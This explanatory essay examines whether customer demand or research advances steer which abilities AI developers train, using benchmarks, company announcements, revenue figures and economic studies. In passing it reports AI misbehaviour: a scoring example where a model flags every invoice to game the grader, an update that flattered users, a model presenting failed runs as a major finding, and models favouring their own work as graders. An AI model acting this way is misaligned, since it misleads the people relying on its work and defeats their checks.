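A training environment is a simulated task with an automatic score. A contractor could build one from the wholesaler's complaint by inventing a company with 400 supplier invoices and a year of bank payments, then planting ten errors in the invoices. The model gets the files, a spreadsheet program and an instruction to list the errors and work out how much the company still owes. The contractor keeps the right answers where the model can't reach them.

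A program then compares the model's finished spreadsheet with the answers and calculates a score:

score = 0.7 × *c* / (10 + *f*) + 0.3 × *b*

Here *c* is the number of planted errors the model found, *f* is the number of false alarms, and *b* is 1 if the amount owed is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model tries the task several times, and its attempts might score as follows.

| Attempt | Errors found | False alarms | Amount owed | Score | Difference from average |
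|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | Right | 0.77 | +0.23 |
| B | 10 | 0 | Wrong | 0.70 | +0.17 |
| C | 5 | 0 | Wrong | 0.35 | –0.18 |
| D | 10 | 390 | Right | 0.32 | –0.22 |

Training then makes the model more likely to work as it did in attempts A and B, and less likely to work as it did in C and D. DeepSeek published a widely used method of this kind in 2024. If all the attempts get the same score, the model has no difference to learn from, so a task that the current model always fails is useless for this kind of training, however much a customer wants it done.

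The formula also reflects choices that the wholesaler never made. In attempt D the model listed every invoice as an error, and it would have got full marks without the penalty for false alarms. Attempt A scores higher than B, although many bookkeepers would prefer B, which found every error and got only the total wrong. The formula gives no credit for a readable spreadsheet or for asking the manager about an odd payment. If the wholesaler cares most about those things, it could be disappointed with the new model even if the model scores very well.

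Companies that test models for businesses already score them on office work. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes tests based on work at airlines, restaurants, manufacturers and the personnel departments of banks. Toloka, which sells data and testing to AI developers, has each model do every task five times and compares each result field by field with an expert's answer. Signal65, a firm that evaluates technology products, generates a new simulated company system for each run, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

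Coding tasks need less preparation because software projects usually come with tests. A contractor can take an old bug, hide the original fix, and count a new fix as correct if the tests pass.

### What developers pay for exercises

In September 2025, The Information reported the best-known figure for spending on training environments: Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The amount discussed was about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing for development in 2025.

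People in the industry told Epoch AI in early 2026 that most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to build, and that business workflows were a fast-growing part of the trade. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. A developer that buys that many tasks that imitate office work evidently expects businesses to pay for the result, although the spending alone can't show whether a customer asked for any particular task.

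### Tests built from paid work

Before paying for exercises, a developer needs to know which kinds of work its models do badly. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to measure this across the American economy. GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and software developers, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of gross domestic product. OpenAI chose occupations with high total wages whose work is done mostly on computers.

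Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task might be to write a legal brief or forecast sales, and it came with the files a worker would need. Other professionals from the same occupation then judged whether the model's work was better than, worse than or as good as a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

The first results were awkward for OpenAI because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, matching or beating the human in just under 48 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's scores then rose quickly, to about 71 per cent with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent with GPT-5.4 the following March. OpenAI limited the GPT-5.2 result to "well-specified knowledge work tasks" in its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New AI Model GPT-5.2 Unlocks ‘Even More Economic Value’*. This limit matters because a lot of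 office work consists of finding out what a client or manager wants.

OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra no longer include GDPval, probably because scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish new models. They include Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer professional projects, on which Astra scored 59.3 per cent.

Government is one of GDPval's nine sectors, with five occupations that include social workers and police supervisors. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose to omit government and real estate from a newer test, GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that a test of frontier models shouldn't choose fields by their share of the economy, because the best model already costs more than it's worth for many tasks. GDPx has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law, quantitative trading and software.

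This omission reflects the judgement of one research firm, SemiAnalysis, and GDPx does cover cybersecurity, which matters a great deal to governments. Still, if developers choose training tasks by the same reasoning, they will train models on a chip designer's work long before they train them on a benefits office's.

### OpenAI's turn to business customers

OpenAI's change of priorities in 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer choosing whose needs to put first. In December 2025, the company hired Denise Dresser, a former head of the office messaging company Slack, to win more business customers. By August, Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on side projects and focus on ChatGPT and on competing with Anthropic for business customers, according to 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report.

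The change did not go smoothly. That same month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Dresser that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. But business sales kept growing, and by November they supplied most of OpenAI's revenue, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

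OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so that it follows a company's templates and includes only the information a document needs. On a companion page for business customers, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI adds that it trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. It also tested the model during training on situations that worry businesses, such as deleting data or sharing a confidential dashboard too widely.

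Training the model to use fewer tokens is the clearest sign of customers' influence here, because it cuts what OpenAI earns from each task. OpenAI would have little reason to want that unless it expected customers to give the model more work as a result, or to leave for a cheaper rival otherwise. Using fewer tokens also frees up scarce chips, so customers' bills may not have been the only motive.

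All of this rests on OpenAI's own description of its training, which outsiders can't check against the training data. OpenAI's published scores are a partial check. They seem to show that Astra became much better at many things, including office work, so they aren't clear evidence of a model built for the office. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Astra scored 41.4 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for OpenAI's previous leading model. But its score also rose from 22.4 to 64.6 per cent on a test of scientific computing, and from 5.5 to 39 per cent on a test of recent software vulnerabilities. The tests differ in difficulty, so these gains aren't strictly comparable.

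Brockman made the commercial priority explicit in a memo to staff on 3 December 2026, which Bloomberg saw and reported the next day. According to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, Brockman wrote that the company's guiding measure would be "time-discounted revenue". He wrote that staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and should plan six months ahead instead of two years. He described weekly users as a proxy that needs "a second step to turn into revenue".

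Discounting means treating money as worth less the later it arrives. Suppose OpenAI discounts at 30 per cent a year and can train its next model for one of two abilities. The first would bring in $100 million in six months, worth about $88 million today. The second would bring in $140 million in two years, worth about $83 million today. OpenAI would choose the first, although the second would earn more. The company hasn't published a discount rate, but any substantial rate favours abilities that an existing group of customers will pay for soon.

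The memo also accepts that OpenAI will sometimes build first for "people and companies who can pay for a new capability". This covers individuals with expensive subscriptions as well as companies, and it concerns only who gets a capability first. Neely (2026), in the consultant's note *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, goes a little far in reading it as a change in whom the product is for. Brockman also said that OpenAI would continue long-term projects such as drug development and keep investing in its strongest reasoning models.

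Investors were a major reason for the memo. Brockman told staff that a listed company would face more scrutiny of its business results. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its target, and it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Customer demand for particular abilities now influences OpenAI's plans more, partly because investors want to see sales.

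The memo came too late to affect GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and November. It is evidence about what OpenAI will build in 2027.

### The customers who test a model first

Shortly before a release, developers let selected customers try the new model on their own work. OpenAI quotes four of them in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, ran the model on its internal tests and praised the model's clearer reports. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, tried it on legal work. Jane Street, a trading firm, tested its coding and intuition for trading, and Higgsfield AI used it for creative projects. IT Brief UK reports that Canva, the design company, also tested the model on Canva's own code, data and internal documents before the wider release.

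Most of these testers are application companies, and the same was true a year earlier. AiNews' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work* names 13 companies that tried GPT-5.2 early, including Notion, Shopify, Zoom and Databricks, and all of them make software. They are useful testers because they have engineers who can measure a model's performance, and they already know what thousands of their users complain about. A hospital or builder that uses AI through their products has to rely on them to report its problems to the model's developer.

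Some of these customers have more lasting influence because they write the tests that developers report scores on. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists the results OpenAI chose to report in November, including scores on Cognition's FrontierCode and on a legal test that carries Harvey's name. When a developer reports its score on a customer's test, its researchers have a reason to raise that score in the next model, and the customer in effect defines good work for its whole field.

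The published record of these trials is one-sided, since OpenAI picks the quotations and the customers get publicity and early access. It also doesn't show whether a tester's criticism changed anything. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks the model abandoned too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, so it was evidently still adjusting the model during the trial, possibly in response to such complaints.

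OpenAI's staff test a model before any customer does. They had GPT-6 Astra for weeks before its launch and used it to edit video and repair software. Their complaints can reach the researchers within an hour. A developer is therefore likely to notice faults that bother programmers and marketing staff sooner than faults that bother nurses.

Access to GPT-6 Astra also widened in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defensive cybersecurity got it first, and subscribers and businesses followed within days. OpenAI had earlier slowed the release for extra safety tests because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

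### Consumers and the flattering update

Consumers use ChatGPT for different tasks from those OpenAI's business customers pay for. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues automatically classified about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. By June 2025, 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Practical advice, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of use, and programming only about 4 per cent.

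OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra look very different. Of the 40 results, 16 are for computer use, professional work or coding, and none is for everyday advice. OpenAI's November results for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol do include LifeVal, apparently a test of everyday tasks. Not every result follows business demand, since one test labelled as professional work involves transcribing string quartet scores.

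Consumers' preferences can still change a model directly, without any payment. ChatGPT's users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and millions of these ratings show which answers people enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings as a reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, including some dangerous ones. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

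According to OpenAI's account, published that May, the new reward had weakened another one that had limited flattery. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The training rewarded answers that please people in the moment, which people do want, but they also want good advice, and a thumbs-up measures that badly.

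OpenAI promised afterwards to test for flattery, to let volunteers try some updates early and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release even when its other test results are good. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering answers in its tests had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, so OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and made GPT-5 warmer. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026. There is no sign that the protests also changed which abilities OpenAI trained for.

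### Why easily scored work comes first

Training by trial and error requires a score for each attempt, so a model that tries 10,000 tasks 64 times each needs 640,000 scores. A person who spends 15 minutes on each would need 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work, whereas a program can score a spreadsheet in a second. Developers therefore have a strong reason to choose tasks that a program can check, even when customers would pay more for something else.

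They can partly get around this by having another model score the work against written criteria, but the scorer needs good judgement. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71 per cent). Training can still exploit small errors in a grader, because the model gets thousands of chances to find answers that the grader overrates.

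Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work to see how far their performance falls short of their results on easily scored tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes checking each model's work by hand against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work that takes judgement.

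One of GPT-6 Astra's failures shows why that distinction matters. While running an experiment on other models, it set their token limits so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about the models. A program that only checked whether the experiment ran and the report had a conclusion would have given the work a good score.

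*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 about 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. So models that score equally on the usual tests can differ a lot in work that a person has to read and judge. The models also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which is worrying for any developer that uses models as graders.

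Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and its work isn't typical of a bank or a factory. The test doesn't prove that the choice of training tasks caused the difference between the two models, but other evidence suggests it did. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, with 19.3 per cent, but find OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with". They blame very heavy training by trial and error, combined with poor examples of good behaviour. This is a guess from outside OpenAI, though it fits what the early testers told Keverenge.

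Freelance projects show the same weakness on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, tests AI agents on real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a paying client would accept the result. When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for only 2.5 per cent of projects, around the time OpenAI reported 71 per cent on GDPval. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 per cent on the index. The results of the two tests don't contradict each other, because many of the index's projects involve video or 3D design, which GDPval mostly excludes.

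Developers' preference for tasks that are easy to score weakens the link between what customers pay for and what developers train models to do. A company might value a model that asks questions at the right time far more than one that is slightly better at code, but coding is much easier to train. This preference doesn't especially favour businesses over governments. A program can check whether an attack on a computer network worked as easily as it can check a software repair, while a diplomat's letter is as hard to score as an advertising campaign.

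Models still improve at the neglected work, but more slowly. Epoch AI dropped the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now use AI for part of that task.

### Customers who move quickly to new models

Developers have to do all of this quickly because most of their revenue comes from recently released models. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that models no more than six months old bring in over 80 per cent of the company's revenue. If that held in the third quarter of 2026, these models earned at least $13.6 billion of the $17.0 billion total. A developer that released nothing for a year would have to rely on revenue from models that its customers would normally have stopped using.

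The pace of releases fits this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, at a 20 per cent lower price, and introduced it under the heading "A new standard for professional work". Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months, making improvements that a customer notices in the first week. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the new version was up to 30 per cent faster than Fable 5.1 and considerably cheaper, and that Anthropic's testers found it communicated more clearly.

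Developers also contribute to the fast turnover by withdrawing old models, making the newest one the default in their own products and often charging less for it, so a customer may change models without deciding to. Some businesses are also more cautious than the revenue figure suggests. OpenAI leaves GPT-6 Astra off in business accounts until an administrator turns it on. Mowshowitz thinks that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Anthropic's smaller Opus 5.5.

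The turnover of models still affects which customers developers listen to. In the few months between models, a developer can add training exercises and adjust a model's behaviour, but it can hardly redesign the model from scratch. A business that reports a problem in September and can test a fix in October may see the result in November's model. An agency on a classified network, where new versions arrive late, may be commenting on a model that the developer has already replaced.

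## Whether demand causes the direction of development

Demand causes the direction of development only if developers would have trained their models for other abilities had their customers wanted something else. Businesses supply most of the leading developers' revenue and try new models before release, but these developers might have built much the same models for other customers.

### How a developer chooses between abilities

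Economists generally expect a company to aim its research at whatever promises the highest return. For a single ability, a developer could estimate this as:

expected return = *p* × *M* × *s* / *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the research succeeds, *M* is the size of the market, *s* is the share the developer would capture, and *c* is the cost of the research. Customers largely determine *M*, the state of the science largely determines *p* and *c*, and *s* depends on rivals.

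Suppose a developer has enough researchers to work on contract negotiation or database repair, but not both. The last row of the table shows how the developer's estimate for negotiation changes after somebody invents a better training method.

| Ability | Chance of success | Market | Share | Research cost | Expected sales per dollar of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating contracts | 10% | $20 billion | 30% | $500 million | $1.20 |
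| Repairing databases | 80% | $4 billion | 30% | $200 million | $4.80 |
| Negotiating contracts, new method | 60% | $20 billion | 30% | $500 million | $7.20 |

At first the developer chooses database repair, although the market for negotiation is five times as large. Customers would have to spend $80 billion on negotiation for the two returns to be equal. The new method then makes negotiation the better choice, even though demand has not changed. An advance in research caused the developer to move into the larger market, but an outsider might attribute the move to demand.

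### Why "demand" is hard to test

Loose definitions of demand make this mistake easier. Mowery and Rosenberg found in 1979 that most of the studies they reviewed defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term covered other kinds of influences. In economics, market demand means how much people will buy at each price, which is much narrower than a need or a wish. Office workers have wanted to stop processing invoices for generations, so that wish can't explain why models learned to read invoices in the 2020s rather than the 1990s.

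Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that researchers had picked innovations because they succeeded and had left out basic research. Nearly every successful product has willing buyers, so researchers who study only successes will find demand in nearly every case. They would need to include failures to show whether demand made the difference. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand was necessary for innovation, but not that it was enough.

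*A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) found the evidence on technology push and demand pull inconclusive overall.

### Evidence from drug research

Even precise sales data can mislead, because a good product creates a large market for itself. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this problem by studying how the ageing of the population changed the American drug market. The large generation born after the Second World War was mostly under 30 in the 1970s and between 30 and 60 in the 1990s. As these people aged, the market for drugs for the middle-aged grew and the market for drugs for the young shrank, for reasons unrelated to the drugs themselves.

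The two economists sorted drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from the late 1990s to estimate how much people of each age spent on each category. They held that spending pattern fixed and calculated how changes in population and income alone would have changed each category's potential market between 1970 and 2000. They then compared these changes with the number of new drugs the Food and Drug Administration approved.

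A 1 per cent larger potential market led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. The estimate was similar for drugs with a new active ingredient. This seemingly large increase was roughly in proportion to actual drug use, which a separate survey suggested also rose by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the potential market.

The result held when Acemoglu and Linn accounted for public research funding. However, when they gave small drug categories the same weight as large ones, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell to 1.8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate also lost significance when they left out antibiotics.

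The finding is about how companies divided their research between diseases. Total research seems to have responded much less to total market size, though other changes over those decades make that comparison unreliable. The evidence is therefore more relevant to the direction of research than to its pace.

Their theory also allows for technology push. When interest rates are low, it predicts that new drugs will appear at a rate proportional to *δ* × *m*, where *δ* is the number of discoveries per dollar of research and *m* is the size of the market. If research is far more productive for some diseases than for others, market size may explain little. In this case market size explained a good deal, which is the best reason to think paying customers can redirect research.

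It is harder to trace an improvement to particular customers' demand in AI than in drug development, because one AI model serves many markets. A drug company usually knows which disease it is working on, while a developer that trains a model for one kind of work often finds that it has also become better at several others.

### The case for technology push

The research behind today's models came before many customers were asking for it. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that each tenfold increase in computing reduced a model's error in predicting text by about 11 per cent, as long as the model and its training data grew too. This gave OpenAI reason to expect that a larger model would predict text better, but it didn't show who would buy one.

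In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Start-ups found out only after OpenAI began selling access that people would pay for the advertisements the model wrote.

A supporter of demand pull can answer that investors expected sales long before there were any. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, presumably hoping for a return. Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that drug companies respond to changes in market size 10 to 20 years ahead, so expected demand can guide research.

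But drug companies can forecast how many 60-year-olds there will be, whereas nobody in 2019 could have said who the main buyers of a language model would be or what they would use it for. Investors may have paid for GPT-3 because they hoped for profit, but researchers couldn't have known which abilities customers would want, so the direction of development in 2020 came mainly from the research.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated aims fit this account, since neither mentions a particular customer. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to artificial general intelligence, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

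Stated aims are weak evidence by themselves, because claiming a grand purpose helps a company recruit staff. OpenAI's definition also refers to work that people pay for. A developer interested only in profit might pursue general ability too, because an improvement in general reasoning can earn money in hundreds of markets at once. *M* in the formula above would then be the sum of those markets.

### Abilities that nobody ordered

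Some of the most striking abilities that AI models gained in 2026 were in fields with few paying customers. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of what computers can approximate efficiently, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model.

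One of the problems in that second paper, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Experts had believed the number of steps must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The new method reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that would save about 1 per cent of the steps, even with no extra overhead. The result matters a great deal to theorists, but hardly any business would pay for it.

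The market for mathematical research is also small. If 100,000 mathematicians each paid $200 a month for a model, they would spend $240 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's run rate in October 2026.

Cryptography is a less clear example. Intelligence agencies would pay well for new ways to break codes, so they are potential buyers of the weaknesses that unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic found. But the NSA asked both companies to pause the research, and neither has said it did the work for a customer.

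Demand may still have contributed to these abilities indirectly, through training for paid work. Fixing a large program and proving a theorem both require a model to keep track of many conditions, notice its own errors and try again. A developer that trained a model on millions of coding exercises because businesses pay for coding might also make the model better at mathematics without planning to.

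Developers' accounts differ on whether their models' mathematical ability came from general training or from deliberate work on mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. OpenAI's researchers attributed their result to general training methods rather than methods made for the competition. Google DeepMind said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions. At least one leading developer therefore pursued mathematics deliberately.

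In an Nvidia experiment described in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), Chen and colleagues trained two small models by trial and error, first on mathematics alone and then on code alone. The mathematics training raised scores by 15 and 17 percentage points on a mathematics competition and by 6 to 7 points on a coding test. The code training then improved coding and did little or no harm to mathematics. The models had already had extensive mathematical training by then, so the experiment doesn't show how much coding practice would help a model without that training.

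These results give developers a commercial reason to train models on mathematics, because it improves the coding that businesses pay for. Mathematics is also easy to score, and a famous proof is good publicity. Demand for code may therefore have encouraged mathematical training, but that doesn't mean customers wanted proofs. The new theorems are probably by-products of a general research programme, with coding customers providing some of the money and a reason to improve reasoning.

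### Developers as their own customers

AI developers also use their own models, and they may be the most valuable customers for some abilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, the typical respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

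Anthropic tests its models on some skills that are of little use to ordinary businesses but useful to a company that spends billions of dollars on training runs. At every release, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

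An ability that cut Anthropic's research and development costs by 10 per cent would save about $1.9 billion a year at the company's spending rate in the first half of 2026, eight times what the hypothetical 100,000 mathematicians would pay. Anthropic would have good reason to train for that ability even without any outside customer.

Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus as putting such automation at the core of its business plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, sees a more than 60 per cent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That belief gives a founder a reason to prioritise skill at AI research over abilities that would sell better next year.

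Counting Anthropic's own use as demand would repeat the mistake that Mowery and Rosenberg criticised, because if a researcher's wish for a better research tool counts as demand, so does almost any technology push. It is more useful to ask whether the company's needs differ from its customers'. For coding they mostly don't, so the influence of the company's own use is very hard to separate from that of customer demand.

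The difference is clearer when a developer keeps a model to itself. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Customers' payments would still help fund such a model, but only the developer's staff would use it. Their needs could then determine which abilities mattered, although the company would still need something to sell.

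So far, internal use has probably affected the pace of research more than its direction. In one experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent for about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

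### What Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon shows

The best test of whether a customer influences development is to see what changes when the developer loses that customer for a reason unrelated to the product. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because it resembles a trial that nobody designed. Something close to one happened in 2026, when Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in a dispute over contract terms. As with the ageing of drug buyers, the change in demand did not come from a change in the technology.

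Anthropic's revenue run rate was just over $19 billion on 3 March, days after the break, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). By 31 October it was about $81 billion. That $62 billion increase was 124 times the $500 million a year that Anthropic's head of public sector had expected from governments.

Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's money to keep growing or to pay for new models, and it did not make up for the loss by turning to consumers. Enterprise customers supplied more than 80 per cent of its business in January, according to an article on LightSource's website, and 80 per cent around the middle of the year, according to PitchBook.

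However, the experiment is a poor guide to how much more Anthropic would have earned with the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic's run rate more than doubled in the two months before the break, then took about eight months to quadruple. The exclusion could have caused some of that slowdown, since LightSource also reports that defence contractors were dropping Anthropic's technology.

The timing suggests that other causes mattered more. The run rate passed $30 billion in April, and the marked slowdown came in the third quarter. Mowshowitz points to Anthropic's weaker models, its rules on keeping Fable customers' data, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

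Other changes helped Anthropic grow and may have hidden the cost of the exclusion. The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* attributes the growth early in the year particularly to Claude Code, which was already spreading among programmers before the break. Computing was also scarce, so Anthropic could sell other customers the capacity that the Pentagon no longer used. A developer with idle chips would have suffered more from losing the same customer. The dispute may also have won Anthropic some subscribers who agreed with its position.

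The exclusion was also incomplete. A judge suspended part of it and some agencies reportedly used Mythos anyway, so Anthropic probably kept some of its government business.

OpenAI is a rough comparison because it kept its Pentagon work and took on more. Its quarterly revenue rose by about 75 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2026, while Anthropic's rose about 3.6-fold, so Anthropic evidently didn't need a defence customer to grow faster. The comparison can't show how much the Pentagon was worth to either company, because OpenAI started the year with far more consumers and fewer sales of coding agents.

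Revenue is even weaker evidence of the direction of development. Anthropic's sales could have grown just as fast whether in March it stopped its work on Claude's reading of intelligence documents or doubled it. Some of the models it released later in the year were probably in development before the break, so any change in priorities might not appear until 2027.

To test whether demand changes the direction of development, researchers would have to measure the models themselves. They could compare Claude's progress on work that mainly governments want, such as understanding rare dialects, with its progress on accounting and software, both before and after the exclusion. They would also have to do this for the models of OpenAI and Google, which kept their defence work. If Claude fell behind their models only on the government tasks, the Pentagon's demand had probably influenced its training.

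Even that would not show how business demand affects development, because Anthropic's business customers never left. The closest equivalent for business demand would be a sharp fall in one industry's spending for reasons unrelated to AI. If a banking crisis halved banks' software budgets, for example, researchers could check whether the next few models improved more slowly at financial work than at law or engineering.
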